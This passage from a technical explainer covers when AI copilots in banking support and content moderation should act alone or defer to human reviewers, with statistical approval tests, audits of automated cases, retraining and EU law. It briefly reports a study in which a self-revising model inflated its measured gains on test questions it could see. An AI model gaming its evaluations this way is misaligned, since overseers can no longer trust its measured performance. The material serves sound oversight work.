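Here *h* is the probability that the expert is right about the case. Suppose the best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance. The output is 0.7/1.9, or 0.37, for that answer and 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, for "defer", so the case goes to the expert. Both outputs have the same denominator, so picking the highest one means choosing whichever of the model and the expert is more likely to be right. The method can also include a cost for consulting the expert.

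Learning to defer can affect fairness too. Madras and colleagues argue that if reviewers are biased against a group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases. They tested their methods with simulated decision-makers, because data on real decisions was hard to obtain and evaluate. They therefore knew the reviewers' weaknesses in advance, which a support centre wouldn't.

### Why override logs are not enough

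To train a model this way, a company needs the input, the right answer and the expert's independent answer for each case. Copilot logs don't contain the independent answer, because the operator saw the model's proposal before deciding. They show how people judge a proposal, not what they would have decided without it. Mozannar and Sontag describe accepting or rejecting a model's output as the reverse of their setting, because the person accepting or rejecting decides whether to rely on the model.

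An operator's answer after seeing the copilot's proposal can be better or worse than the one they would have given unaided. An operator who would have chosen the right refund procedure alone may accept a plausible but wrong one from the copilot. Another may have forgotten a rule and remember it only on seeing the copilot apply it. We can't tell from an acceptance whether either of these happened. Even a correction isn't an independent answer, since the operator may have kept the proposal's overall approach and changed only one detail.

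The evidence the company needs depends on what operators see when the system defers. If they see the doubtful proposal, the company needs the fix and spoil rates from copilot mode. If they start with an empty message box, it needs to know how well they work unaided. In the framework of Madras and colleagues, the person makes their own decision after the model defers.

Copilot logs don't give the fix and spoil rates directly either, because an operator can replace a wrong message with another wrong one, or a correct message with an equally good one. Lonkar recommends recording whether a reviewer corrected an error, accepted an error, changed a correct output unnecessarily or escalated an unclear case. Someone has to establish the right answer independently to distinguish these outcomes.

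T-Tech has records of operators' unaided work from its logging phase. If someone checked a sample of these for correctness, T-Tech could estimate how often operators are right on their own for each type of request. The estimate would become less reliable as procedures changed and as operators got used to working with the copilot.

### When there are too few reviewers

So far, we have assumed that the company can buy as many reviews as it wants at a fixed price, but in practice the operators on shift can review only so many cases. Suppose they can review 200 of the 1,000 cases in the original example. The company gives them the 100 cases in the bottom band and half of the third band. The system then handles 800 cases alone and gets 31 of them wrong, a selective error rate of 3.9%. No threshold satisfies both the 3% limit and the limit on staff. The company has to hire more people, make customers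 wait, accept more errors or improve the model.

When staff are scarce, time spent reviewing one case is time taken from another, so the length of each review also matters. In the table above, 100 reviews remove about 23 errors in the bottom band and about 8 in the third. If a case from the bottom band takes 20 minutes and one from the third takes 4, an hour of review removes 0.7 errors in the bottom band and 1.2 in the third. The operators should start with the third band, even though the model is less certain about the bottom one.

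Lonkar treats selective automation as this kind of problem, with limits on both the remaining risk and the capacity for review. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the approach. Demand also varies during the day, so a threshold that suits a quiet morning may produce a long queue by the afternoon. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) studies how a system can learn how much to automate while cases are queuing. The section "Finding errors in cases nobody reviews" covers this subject.

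### Showing no suggestion

The system can also hand a case to a person without showing its proposal. This makes sense if reading and checking the proposal would take more time than the proposal is likely to save.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out a rule for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that suggests code as a person types. They studied the version from August 2022, so their figures are of historical interest, but the reasoning still applies. If waiting times matter to the programmer, a suggestion is worth showing only if the probability that the programmer will accept it is at least:

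(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it)

For example, if checking takes 5 seconds, waiting takes 1, writing takes 30 and editing takes 10, the threshold is 6/20, or 30%. Below that, the programmer is better off without the suggestion.

The researchers couldn't predict these times well from the logs, so they used only a model of whether programmers would accept a suggestion. They trained and tested it on about 169,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. On past data, the method would have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. It would have ruled out about half of the hidden suggestions before they were generated, based on the code already on the screen.

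A more aggressive setting would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, including about a fifth of all those that programmers had accepted, compared with about 6% at the first setting. Programmers had rejected 91.3% of the suggestions it would have hidden, a share only slightly lower than at the first setting.

Mozannar and colleagues warn against treating acceptance as the goal. With part of a correct solution already written, they used a model that predicts acceptance to choose how much of the rest to show. In at least 40 of 164 programming problems, the model gave its highest score to the first token alone, often just a word or a symbol. A short fragment is easy to accept but saves little work. They also note that a programmer may learn something from a suggestion and still reject it. Their test couldn't show whether hiding suggestions made anyone more productive.

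In customer support, hiding a doubtful proposal could also prevent it from misleading the operator. In the bottom band of the earlier example, 83% of cases end up right when reviewers see the proposal. If operators working alone would get 90% of those cases right, the company should hide the proposal. To find out, it can hide the proposal in a random share of deferred cases and have someone check the results both with and without it. The cases handled without a proposal would also supply the independent human answers that copilot logs lack.

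## Evidence needed to automate more cases

A threshold may look safe only because the reviewed sample happened to contain few errors. Chatrath and colleagues guarded against this by aiming five percentage points above their target. A statistical test is more precise because it bases the safety margin on the number of cases people have reviewed.

### When reviewers find no errors

Suppose a support centre wants to automate phone number changes that score at least 0.8, as long as fewer than 5% of them go wrong. Reviewers check a sample of these cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, a sample of 20 cases would still have no errors about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so an error-free sample of 20 is weak evidence. With 59 cases, that chance falls to just under 5%, so an error-free sample shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

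Lonkar gives the general formula. If η is the error rate to rule out and α is the accepted risk of a wrong approval, the number of error-free cases must be at least log α / log(1 − η). For 95% confidence, α is 0.05:

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives almost the same numbers. Only cases that the system would have handled alone count towards these numbers, so if 40% of requests meet the threshold, the centre needs about 750 requests to get 299 that count.

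A sample with errors can still pass if it is larger. To rule out a 5% error rate, the centre needs 93 cases if one is wrong, 124 if two are wrong and 153 if three are. It has to choose the sample size in advance, because adding cases after a failure gives the system a second chance to pass by luck.

A small test also fails many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 2% will get all 59 cases right only about 30% of the time. A test with 181 cases that allows up to four errors gives the same protection against a 5% error rate, and the same system would pass it about 70% of the time.

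The arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier often share the same errors, as do actions in one support session. If 299 reviewed actions come from only 60 sessions, and a misunderstanding tends to cause errors throughout a session, the actions may provide little more evidence than 60 independent cases would.

The reviewers also have to recognise errors. If they catch only 70% of them, finding none in a sample of 59 shows that the rate of errors they would catch is below 5%, so the true rate could be as high as 7.1%. Ordinary copilot acceptances are therefore weak evidence for approval, and the centre should have someone check the sample against the rules or the eventual outcome.

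### Trying many thresholds

The 5% risk of a wrong approval applies to a single test. If a company runs 20 independent tests on systems that are all just bad enough that they should fail, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The company may then deploy the system that passed and believe it has 95% confidence in that system.

Testing 20 thresholds on the same cases is less risky than running 20 independent tests, because the samples overlap and the results tend to agree. But the risk can still be well above 5%. A company that tests a new version every week until one passes has the same problem. If each test uses new cases, the 64% figure is about right for 20 weeks.

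The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of a wrong approval by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a total risk of 5% becomes 0.25% per test. Ruling out a 5% error rate then takes 117 error-free cases per threshold, about twice the 59 needed for a single test.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a general method for setting thresholds. The company tests each candidate threshold and corrects for the number of tests. It may then choose any threshold that passes, even the one with the highest coverage on the same data, because the correction already accounts for every threshold that passed.

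The company can avoid the correction by fixing the order of the tests before looking at the data. It might start at a threshold of 0.99, then try 0.98, and stop at the first failure. This works well when lower thresholds are usually riskier, but a chance failure near the start ends the search early.

### Cho and Sun's method

*Learn then Test* starts from a set of labelled cases. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) also specifies how to collect the labels. It covers systems in which one model writes an answer and another, the verifier, scores it and gives feedback. If the score is too low, the first model revises the answer and tries again. The verifier has the same role as the critic in T-Tech's system.

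A rule for such a system consists of a threshold and a limit on the number of attempts. The system releases the first answer that reaches the threshold, and it hands the task to a person if no answer does so within the limit. The method chooses a rule as follows:

1. The company lists the candidate rules. It also sets the highest acceptable error rate among released answers, such as 5%, and the accepted risk of choosing a rule that exceeds it, such as 10%.
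2. For each pilot task, the company picks one of the thresholds at random and runs the system until an answer reaches it or the attempts run out.
3. If an answer reaches the threshold, an expert marks it right or wrong. The company also records the tasks on which no answer did, and it continues until it has a fixed number of expert labels.
4. For each rule, the company counts the answers that the rule would have released and how many of them were wrong. It then calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly 5%. This is the rule's *p-value*.
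5. The company corrects for testing many rules. It starts with the rule that has the strongest evidence, requires a very low p-value from it, relaxes the requirement slightly for the next, and stops at the first failure.
6. Among the approved rules, it chooses the one that released answers on the largest share of its pilot tasks. If no rule passes, people handle everything.

Experts label only answers that the system would have released. The same label can be used for rules with different attempt limits, because an answer that passes on the third attempt is the same whether the limit is three attempts or ten. It usually can't be reused for a different threshold, because at a higher threshold the system may reject that answer and release a later one.

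Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about financial reports, with thresholds of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 and up to ten attempts, giving 30 possible rules. For expert labels, they used a benchmark's answers, which they had checked and corrected, so the experiment doesn't include the mistakes that live reviewers would make. They repeated the rule selection 30 times for each number of labels and tested the chosen rules on 1,000 other questions.

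| Expert labels | Average coverage | Error rate of released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |

The choice was close to all or nothing, although the averages make coverage appear to grow steadily. With 1,000 labels, 27 of the 30 repetitions ended with no rule approved. With 5,000 labels, 29 ended with the same rule approved, which required a perfect score within ten attempts and covered 25% of the questions. The extra labels made approval more likely but did not improve the system.

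So many labels were needed partly because most of them went to thresholds other than the one eventually approved. Lower thresholds let through far more answers, so experts spent more time reviewing them. Judging by the published coverage figures, no more than about 130 of the first 1,000 labels can have been for answers with a perfect score. The approved rule needed at least 88 such answers without an error, and a single error among 100 would have prevented approval. A company that already suspects which threshold will work could avoid many reviews by testing fewer thresholds.

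Cho and Sun also tried releasing answers after several high scores in a row, without expert labels. Requiring five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 covered 76.90% of questions, but 5.72% of the released answers were wrong, which exceeded the 5% limit. Requiring three consecutive perfect scores met the limit but covered only 1.30% of questions.

### Why a good system may still fail the test

On a harder set of questions, the rule with the perfect score had an error rate of 1.48% in the pilot data. But with a 5% limit, no rule passed in any of the 30 repetitions, even with 800 labels. With a 10% limit, the rule with the perfect score passed in 22. A low observed error rate is not enough if there are too few reviewed answers to rule out a much higher true rate.

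The number of labels needed depends heavily on the gap between the system's error rate and the limit. In a simulation with a 10% limit, Cho and Sun found that the method needed 600 labels to reach 90% coverage at least nine times in ten when the system's error rate was 5%, and 16,300 when it was 9%. Reducing the gap from five percentage points to one therefore multiplied the number of labels by about 27, close to the 25 that their theory predicts. They also proved that no other method can avoid this inverse-square relationship in general, even if it chooses which answers to review as it goes along.

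A company with a small gap can therefore gain more by improving the model than by paying for more reviews. If retraining cuts the error rate from 9% to 5%, customers get fewer wrong answers and approval costs far less.

### A stricter threshold can raise the error rate

Cho and Sun prove that raising a threshold, say from 0.8 to 0.9, doesn't always make a system safer. In their example, a system gets up to three attempts at each of three tasks. Its second attempt is always wrong, and the other two are always right. At the lowest threshold, the system releases one wrong answer. At the middle threshold, it releases two, because it now rejects a correct first answer and releases the wrong second one. At the highest threshold, it always releases the third attempt, so none of the released answers are wrong.

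Extra attempts can help or harm in practice too. On the harder financial questions, with a threshold of 0.90, 13.46% of the answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 24.68% of those that passed later. With a threshold of 1.00, 6.25% of the answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 0.84% (two of 238) of those that passed later.

T-Tech's critic scores one proposal at a time, so a higher threshold sends more cases to operators but doesn't change the answers in the cases that stay automated. The error rate among automated cases can still rise if the critic scores correct proposals below wrong ones. Suppose 100 automated cases include 5 errors, and a higher threshold sends 40 correct cases back to operators. The remaining 60 cases still include all 5 errors, so the error rate rises from 5% to 8.3%. The company therefore has to test the threshold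 it intends to use.

This also limits a less demanding kind of guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to keep the expected loss at or below a limit, provided that the loss never rises as the setting becomes stricter. For a system like T-Tech's, the number of unreviewed errors per incoming case meets this condition, because raising the threshold can only remove errors from the automated work. To keep the expected number at or below 2% with 999 reviewed cases, the company adds one imaginary error to the count and picks the lowest threshold for which the total is at most 20 in 1,000, which allows up to 19 real errors.

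The limit holds on average over all the samples the company might have drawn, so a company with an unlucky sample could still exceed it. Cho and Sun's method and *Learn then Test* instead limit the chance of exceeding it. The selective error rate can rise with the threshold, and for losses like that the conformal method can miss its target by a wide margin. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to the selective error rate, but the guarantee becomes looser the more the chosen threshold moves when one case is left out. If the critic ranks cases well, the threshold should move very little.

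### When future cases differ from the pilot

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the reviewed ones. A pilot in a quiet month is weak evidence of how the copilot will perform in the week after a new credit card launches, even if the pilot includes many cases. Cho and Sun's method also assumes that neither the model that writes the answers nor the verifier changes.

T-Tech instead updates its evidence continuously. During calibration, Borovkov and colleagues keep a rolling estimate of the share of critic-approved actions that operators would accept, and compare it with their target, such as 90%. They adjust the threshold without testing many values on live traffic, so they are less likely to choose one that did well by chance.

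A rolling estimate can follow changes that a one-off test would miss. But T-Tech doesn't report a confidence level for its estimate, and without one, a system can easily meet the target by chance. If operators accept 184 of 200 actions, the estimate is 92%, which is above the target. A system with a true acceptance rate of exactly 90% would do at least this well about one time in five. The company would need more than 600 actions at 92% to be 95% confident that the true rate was above 90%.

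It is also unclear where the verdicts on single actions come from once the system acts alone, since operators then see only the end of the case. A support centre could use both approaches, with a formal test before it automates a slice and a rolling estimate afterwards. ("Finding errors in cases nobody reviews" covers monitoring after approval.)

### Approving a retrained model

An approval covers one policy, one critic and one threshold. After retraining, a proposal that used to score 0.75 might score 0.85, so a threshold of 0.8 would let through different cases. T-Tech therefore recalibrates the threshold after every retraining, and the new policy and critic go through the calibration phase before they can finish cases alone.

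A better average is not enough for approval, because a retrained model can improve overall while getting worse at one kind of request. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studied this problem in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts. In its main experiment with a language model, a small model answered six kinds of mathematical question and proposed changes to its own instructions. An acceptance rule determined whether each change was adopted. The study compared five rules, with 15 runs of 50 decisions each, and counted a category as lost if its score fell more than 20 percentage points below its starting level at any time.

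| What the rule checks | Runs that lost a category | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Average score only, on a reused test set | 7 of 15 | 44 |
| Average score only, on new questions | 6 of 15 | 40 |
| Average, and each category against the current version | 0 of 15 | 34 |
| Average, and each category against the starting version | 0 of 15 | 37 |
| Average, and each category against its best level so far | 0 of 15 | 34 |

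In all 13 runs that lost a category, the average score was above its starting level when the loss first appeared. One change raised the average from 39% to 61% while the score for simple geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Later changes had repaired the damage by the end of every run, so testing only the final version would have missed it. In a support centre, customers would have dealt with the damaged version until then.

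Checking each category against the current version worked in these short runs, but small losses can add up. If the check allows each update to lower a category by 5 points, five updates can lower it by 25. In longer simulations where improvements in some categories often harmed others, 20% to 58% of runs with this check lost a category, compared with fewer than 1% of runs that checked each category against its starting or best level.

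A support centre could apply this by recording each slice's accuracy when it first approves automation and comparing every later version with that record. Every slice needs enough cases for this comparison. Hamm and Zhang used 100 new questions per category for each decision, which is too few for a formal guarantee. When they simulated a rule strict enough to give that guarantee, with 100 questions per category, only one change passed in 18,000 runs.

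The cases also have to be new. In another experiment, a rule repeatedly used the same 10 questions per category to assess a model's proposed changes, and the model could see the questions. The measured gain was 6.8 points higher than on separate questions. Hiding the questions from the model reduced this difference to 4.6 points. With 40 questions per category, the difference was around one point whether or not the model could see them. A company that trains on its operators' corrections should therefore keep those cases out of the approval test.

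Hamm and Zhang changed only prompts, and they chose tasks on which improvements often conflicted. Retrained models may lose categories more or less often. T-Tech uses a separate model for each type of issue, which should limit how much training on one type harms another, though a model could still get worse on rare requests within its own type.

### Actions that stay with people

The critic's score does not account for how much harm a mistake would do, so a company needs a separate list of actions that people must approve whatever the score.

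One reason to put an action on the list is that an error could cause grave harm. Under Chow's rule, if a review costs €3 and an error costs €50,000, the system should act alone only when the chance of error is below 0.006%. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low would take about 50,000 reviewed cases with no errors.

For rare requests, there may never be enough cases. If a centre receives ten requests of one type a month, it needs two and a half years to collect 299, and the rules may change before then. The company could combine several rare types, but correct cases from some types might then hide errors in another.

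Some actions, such as a transfer to a stranger's account, can't be undone. T-Tech's ethical statement lists irreversible account changes among the actions that need explicit approval. A bank can make some of these actions reversible by adding a delay, for example by holding a transfer for an hour so the customer can cancel it.

Waiting for a person to review a case can also do harm. When a customer reports a stolen card, blocking it at once may be safer than leaving the request in a queue, and the bank can lift the block later. The company has to compare the harm from a wrong action with the harm from delay.

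Lonkar proposes five severity levels for errors in financial documents, from cosmetic mistakes to those that are critical for safety, compliance or legal reasons. The level depends on how the information is used. A wrong date may be minor in a search index but critical if it sets a filing deadline.

Each critical kind of error has its own limit, so good performance elsewhere can't make up for wrong amounts. Lonkar lists seven such kinds, including errors in amounts, identifiers and currencies. Seven separate tests at 95% confidence guarantee only 65% confidence that all seven limits hold. To get 95% for the whole set, the company can divide the accepted 5% risk equally among the seven tests. Ruling out a 0.1% error rate then takes 4,940 error-free cases for each kind, compared with 2,995 for a single test. If no threshold meets every limit, the system shouldn't act alone. Lonkar warns against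 relaxing the threshold after seeing the test errors.

### Legal limits in the European Union

EU law restricts some automated decisions even when the system is accurate. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Answering a customer's question about a SIM would not normally have such effects.

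A company may automate these decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if an operator clicks "approve". In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank whose operators approve almost every proposed refusal could face a similar argument.

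Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but generally not those that handle customer support chats. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't generally require them to approve every output, so a system can lawfully handle some cases alone if the oversight works.

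Under the original Act, these duties were to begin on August 2, 2026 for uses such as credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company planning to automate such decisions should check which date currently applies to its system.

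## Finding errors in cases nobody reviews

Once a company automates the cases above a threshold, people review only the rest, and this selective feedback leaves errors in the automated cases out of the record. The company can retrain on that record every week and never correct those errors.

### How a mistake gets locked in

Suppose a support centre automates a type of request once operators' verdicts suggest the copilot handles at least 75% of such requests correctly. The copilot's first five proposals for reopening a closed account are all correct. Its observed accuracy is 100%, so the centre automates these requests and stops reviewing them.

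Five correct cases in a row are weak evidence that a copilot is accurate. A copilot that is right 55% of the time would get all five right about 5% of the time (0.55⁵), so the 95% lower bound on its accuracy is 55%. A copilot that is right 60% of the time has a 7.8% chance of getting the first five right. If it then handles requests alone, it gets four in ten wrong, and no new verdicts arrive to lower the estimate of its accuracy.

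An estimate of a copilot's accuracy that starts too low tends to be corrected. If a copilot with a true accuracy of 90% gets three of its first five cases wrong, the centre keeps reviewing its work, and later verdicts raise the estimate. The estimates that stay wrong are therefore the ones that were too high.

More labels don't help if they come from the wrong cases. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what happens when someone uses a biased sample to choose between two models. Suppose a retrained policy is one percentage point more accurate than the old one across all cases, but two points less accurate on the cases that reach operators. If one policy is right and the other wrong in about 9% of cases, a company would wrongly keep the old policy about 75% of the time with 100 labels from operators, and about 98% of the time with 1,000.

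### Auditing a random sample

The remedy is an *audit sample*, a set of automated cases that the company picks at random for human review. Suppose a content platform receives 10,000 posts, sends 1,000 to reviewers, and approves the other 9,000 automatically. The platform then audits 2% of those 9,000.

| Route | Posts | Reviewed | Bad posts found | Estimated bad posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to reviewers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
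| Passed automatically | 9,000 | 180 | 3 | 150 |

The platform wants to know its *miss rate*, the share of all bad posts that the system passes. Reviewers found 153 bad posts, three of which the system had passed. Because the platform audited only one in 50 passed posts, those three represent about 150. Adding the 150 bad posts that the system didn't pass gives a total of about 300, so the estimated miss rate is 50%. Dividing three by 153 would give only 2%, because it leaves out the bad posts among those nobody audited.

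This method is called *inverse-probability weighting*, because each reviewed case counts as 1 divided by its probability of review. The selective error rate is 3 in 180, or 1.7%, and needs no weighting here because the audit is a plain random sample of the automated posts. Because bad posts are rare, a system can have a low selective error rate and still miss half of them.

An estimate from three cases is very uncertain. If the audit had found two bad posts instead of three, the estimated miss rate would have been 40%, and if it had found four, 57%. The 95% confidence interval for the number of bad posts among the 9,000 is about 31 to 431, which corresponds to a miss rate between 17% and 74%. If the platform had audited 10% of the passed posts and found 15 bad ones, the estimate would still have been 50%, but the interval would have narrowed to about 36% to 62%.

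A platform can audit some posts at a higher rate than others. If it audits 10% of posts from new accounts and 1% of the rest, each bad post the audit finds counts as 10 if it came from a new account and as 100 otherwise. The platform has to record these probabilities when it draws the sample, because it may not be able to reconstruct them later. Every post handled automatically also needs some chance of being audited. If the platform never audits posts from large advertisers, weighting can't account for the errors in them. User complaints can't replace these audits, since people complain only about errors they notice.

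Weighting also relies on the reviewers' verdicts being correct. "How growing automation changes the reviewers' work" covers how well people spot errors when nearly everything they check is fine.

### Pinterest's PinSieve

Pinterest faced this problem with its system for finding low-quality content, described in *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Fast, simple models settle the easy items first. PinSieve handles the remaining "grey zone" with a small model that processes both images and text and scores how likely each item is to be low-quality. Items below a threshold pass automatically, and the rest go to reviewers. A high score therefore triggers a review, whereas in T-Tech's system it permits automation.

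Pinterest ran PinSieve alongside the previous system for three weeks without letting it affect any items, then put it into production. The share of grey-zone items that passed automatically rose from 20.48% to 41.99%. The estimated miss rate was 13.18%, slightly lower than before. Passing 42% of the items at random would have missed about 42% of the bad ones, so the scores separate good items from bad.

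Reviewers' productivity rose by 25.7% and operating costs fell by 16.2%. Results also arrived the same day instead of the next, which matters because new content gets much of its attention early. Pinterest estimated the miss rate from audits with inverse-probability weighting, but Gao and colleagues give no margin of error, so the small improvement in that rate over the old system may be due to chance. The doubling of automatic passes is much more certain because it doesn't depend on the audits.

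In offline tests, the model passed 46.90% of items with a miss rate of 8.71%. In production, it passed fewer items and missed more of the bad ones. The two sets of items may have differed, but the gap is a good reason to keep auditing after launch.

#### Retraining on selective feedback

Pinterest also studied how to keep the model up to date. These results come from stored data, not live traffic. Over six months of data, the researchers retrained the model each month on 50,000 past examples and tested it on the following month. They compared three approaches:

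- leaving the model unchanged
- retraining on a representative random sample of past cases, known as random replay
- governed replay, which mixes random cases with recent ones and ones the model was unsure about

In governed replay, a program checks each training batch before use. The share of bad items and the spread of scores must stay close to those in live traffic. If either differs too much, the program adds more random cases.

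| Approach | Miss rate if the lowest-scoring 30% pass | Miss rate if the lowest-scoring 50% pass |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 13.00% | 21.69% |
| Random replay | 8.59% | 17.73% |
| Governed replay | 5.95% | 13.29% |

Retraining on random cases helped, and governed replay roughly doubled the improvement, averaged over the monthly tests and again with inverse-probability weighting.

In a separate stress test on the last month of data, Pinterest retrained the model only on cases it had got wrong. When half of the items passed, the model missed 71.92% of bad items, compared with 15.56% with random replay. Random scores would have missed about 50%, so the model had learned to rank bad items below good ones.

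Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to distorted labels, but the choice of training examples may be enough to explain it. When a model that sorts items into good and bad is retrained only on its errors, every label is the opposite of its earlier judgement, so it learns to reverse that judgement. A support centre that retrains only on overrides takes a similar risk.

When its audits find misses, Pinterest also sorts them by cause. Some come from a badly calibrated score, some from the model misreading an image, and some from an unclear content policy. Retraining may fix the first two, but someone has to clarify the policy to fix the third.

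### Reviewing more where evidence is thin

Random audits put as much effort into types of cases that people have reviewed thousands of times as into types they have barely seen. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called KL-PBD that concentrates reviews where little is known and accounts for how busy the reviewers are.

In the experiments with KL-PBD, a language model answers each question 20 times. The number of matching answers sets the question's confidence level, so a question with 18 matching answers goes into level 18. KL-PBD has to learn how accurate the model is at each level, but it receives feedback on an answer only if it defers the question and an expert reviews it.

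For each level, KL-PBD calculates a lower bound on accuracy and treats it as the true accuracy. This bound is much stricter than the 95% bound for the account requests. For a run of 100,000 questions, it uses a risk of about one in 1.15 million instead of 5%, so five correct answers out of five give a lower bound of about 6% instead of 55%. If an error counts four times as much as a review and nobody is waiting, a level needs a lower bound of 75% before the system answers alone, which takes 49 correct answers in a row.

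KL-PBD then applies Chow's rule to this bound, but its penalty for sending a question to review includes the extra waiting this would cause for that question and later ones. The same level of confidence may therefore lead to a review when the experts are idle and to an automatic answer when they have a backlog.

The researchers compared KL-PBD with simpler rules on questions from three datasets. They set a penalty of 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. The table shows the extra penalty over 100,000 questions, relative to the best policy when the accuracy at every level is known in advance. The results are averages over 100 runs with Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

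| Rule | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (NuminaMath) | Medical exams (MedMCQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Use the observed accuracy | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Take the model's confidence at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |

The third rule is the one the support centre used for account requests. On average it did much worse than KL-PBD, but its results depended heavily on luck. With another small model on the harder maths questions, the rule's extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658 across the 100 runs. The runs that deferred least had the highest costs, because early lucky streaks had stopped the reviews that would have exposed the errors.

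Taking the model's confidence at face value beat KL-PBD on the harder maths questions, where agreement between answers was a fairly good guide to accuracy. It failed on the medical questions, where the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. A company can't know how well agreement predicts accuracy in its own cases without reviewing some of them.

Ignoring the queue was even worse. In one test on the medical questions, the experts finished a review in only 20% of rounds. Two versions of the method that ignored waiting had a full queue about half the time, and each had more than 100 times the extra cost of its queue-aware counterpart. Most of this difference disappeared when the experts could review every question immediately.

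KL-PBD assumes that experts are always right and that the accuracy at each level never changes. Once the lower bound on a level's accuracy is high enough, the system stops sending questions at that level to experts, even when they are idle. Using the lower bound protects against a lucky run of early answers, but not against a model that gets worse later, so a company would still need random audits.

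#### Content review with a backlog

Large platforms have far more content than people can check. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month. They point out that a fixed threshold sends too many posts to review at busy times and too few at quiet ones. Their method sends a post to reviewers if the expected harm from relying on the AI's decision outweighs the delay that another review would cause. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

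This rule can still neglect a post whose label would mainly help with later decisions. Lykouris and Weng therefore put such posts in a separate queue that takes priority. The queue holds only one post at a time, so learning doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity. In simulations, this worked better than a rule that considered only the current post.

### What different methods assume about feedback

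Earlier work used random reviews for the same purpose. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that learns the right answer only when it declines to decide. The system starts with a set of possible decision rules and discards any rule it sees make a mistake. When the remaining rules disagree, it sometimes defers at random to find out which are wrong.

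The chance of catching a repeated mistake depends on how often the system defers. If it defers 2% of the relevant cases at random, a mistake will occur about 50 times on average before a reviewer sees it, and has a 5% chance of occurring 148 times unseen. More random deferrals catch mistakes sooner but use more of the reviewers' time. Over a million cases, a system might make about 1,000 mistakes with 1,000 extra deferrals, or 100 mistakes with 10,000 extra deferrals, leaving out constant factors. Gangrade and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this trade-off in general.

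Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, also assume that the system has to pay to see the right answer. In their example, a hospital either tests a patient for a disease or predicts the result from symptoms. With high probability, their method keeps the running error rate below a limit throughout. The number of tests beyond the necessary minimum grows with the square root of the number of patients, so four times as many patients need about twice as many extra tests. The proof holds only if patients keep coming from the same population and their risk follows a particular formula.

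*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) makes the opposite assumption about feedback. Users rate the answers a language model gives, for example with a thumbs up or down, but if the model says "I don't know", nobody finds out whether its answer would have been right.

The method learns a confidence threshold from these ratings, and it can use each rating to evaluate many thresholds. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.8, any threshold up to 0.8 would have let that answer through, so the rating applies to all of them. The method can also work when the questions change, because its guarantee doesn't assume that future cases resemble past ones. Over time, the share of answers that users mark as wrong should approach the target or fall below it.

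This could suit a support centre whose customers can tell whether an answer was right. But the guarantee covers only errors that show up in the ratings. In Kongsilp's simulation, customers often thanked the agent for a failed attempt, so a threshold based on their thanks would have let those failures through.

### Drift

A system that starts out accurate can get worse because of *drift*, a change over time in the cases, the rules or the correct answers. If a bank changes its fee for replacing a card, a copilot may keep quoting the old fee with a score of 0.95. The customers' messages look the same as before, so nothing in the input shows that the answer is now wrong.

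Inputs can also change without causing more errors. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) tested a model that predicted income from census data. The inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota. A company that monitors only inputs can't tell a harmless change from a harmful one, so it also needs reviewed cases.

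#### How long an audit takes to notice

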